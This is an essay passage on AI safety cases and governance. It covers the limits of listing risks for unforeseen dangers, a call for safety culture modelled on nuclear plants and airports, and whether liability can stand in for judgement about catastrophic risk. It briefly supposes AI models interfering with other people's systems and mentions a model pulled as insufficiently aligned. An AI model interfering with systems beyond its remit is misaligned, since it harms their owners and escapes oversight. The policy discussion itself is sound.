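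Safety cases are especially weak on unforeseen risks. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's guidelines but doubts that following all of them would make a sufficiently advanced system safe, and he worries about their reliance on listing risks. A list can support a model estimate, but to claim that the total risk is acceptable, a developer also has to say how much the list may have missed and how dangerous that is. The practical burden therefore includes the epistemic one. A regulator who blocks a model because of unforeseen dangers has to give the same kind of reason, since the objection would otherwise apply to every model.

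David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework and has since left OpenAI, says people need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws, to the culture of AI companies (People Matters, *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*). He wants the companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. A company that always rushes to its next launch may treat its safety case as a formality.

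For smaller harms, developers could go ahead and pay for any damage afterwards. Mowshowitz quotes a critic, Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI should train its models only if it can guarantee that they won't interfere with other people's systems. Mowshowitz would accept some interference if OpenAI could easily afford to pay for the damage and did so, but he considers unbounded damage a very different situation. After human extinction there would be nobody left to compensate, so liability can't replace a judgement about that risk before training starts.
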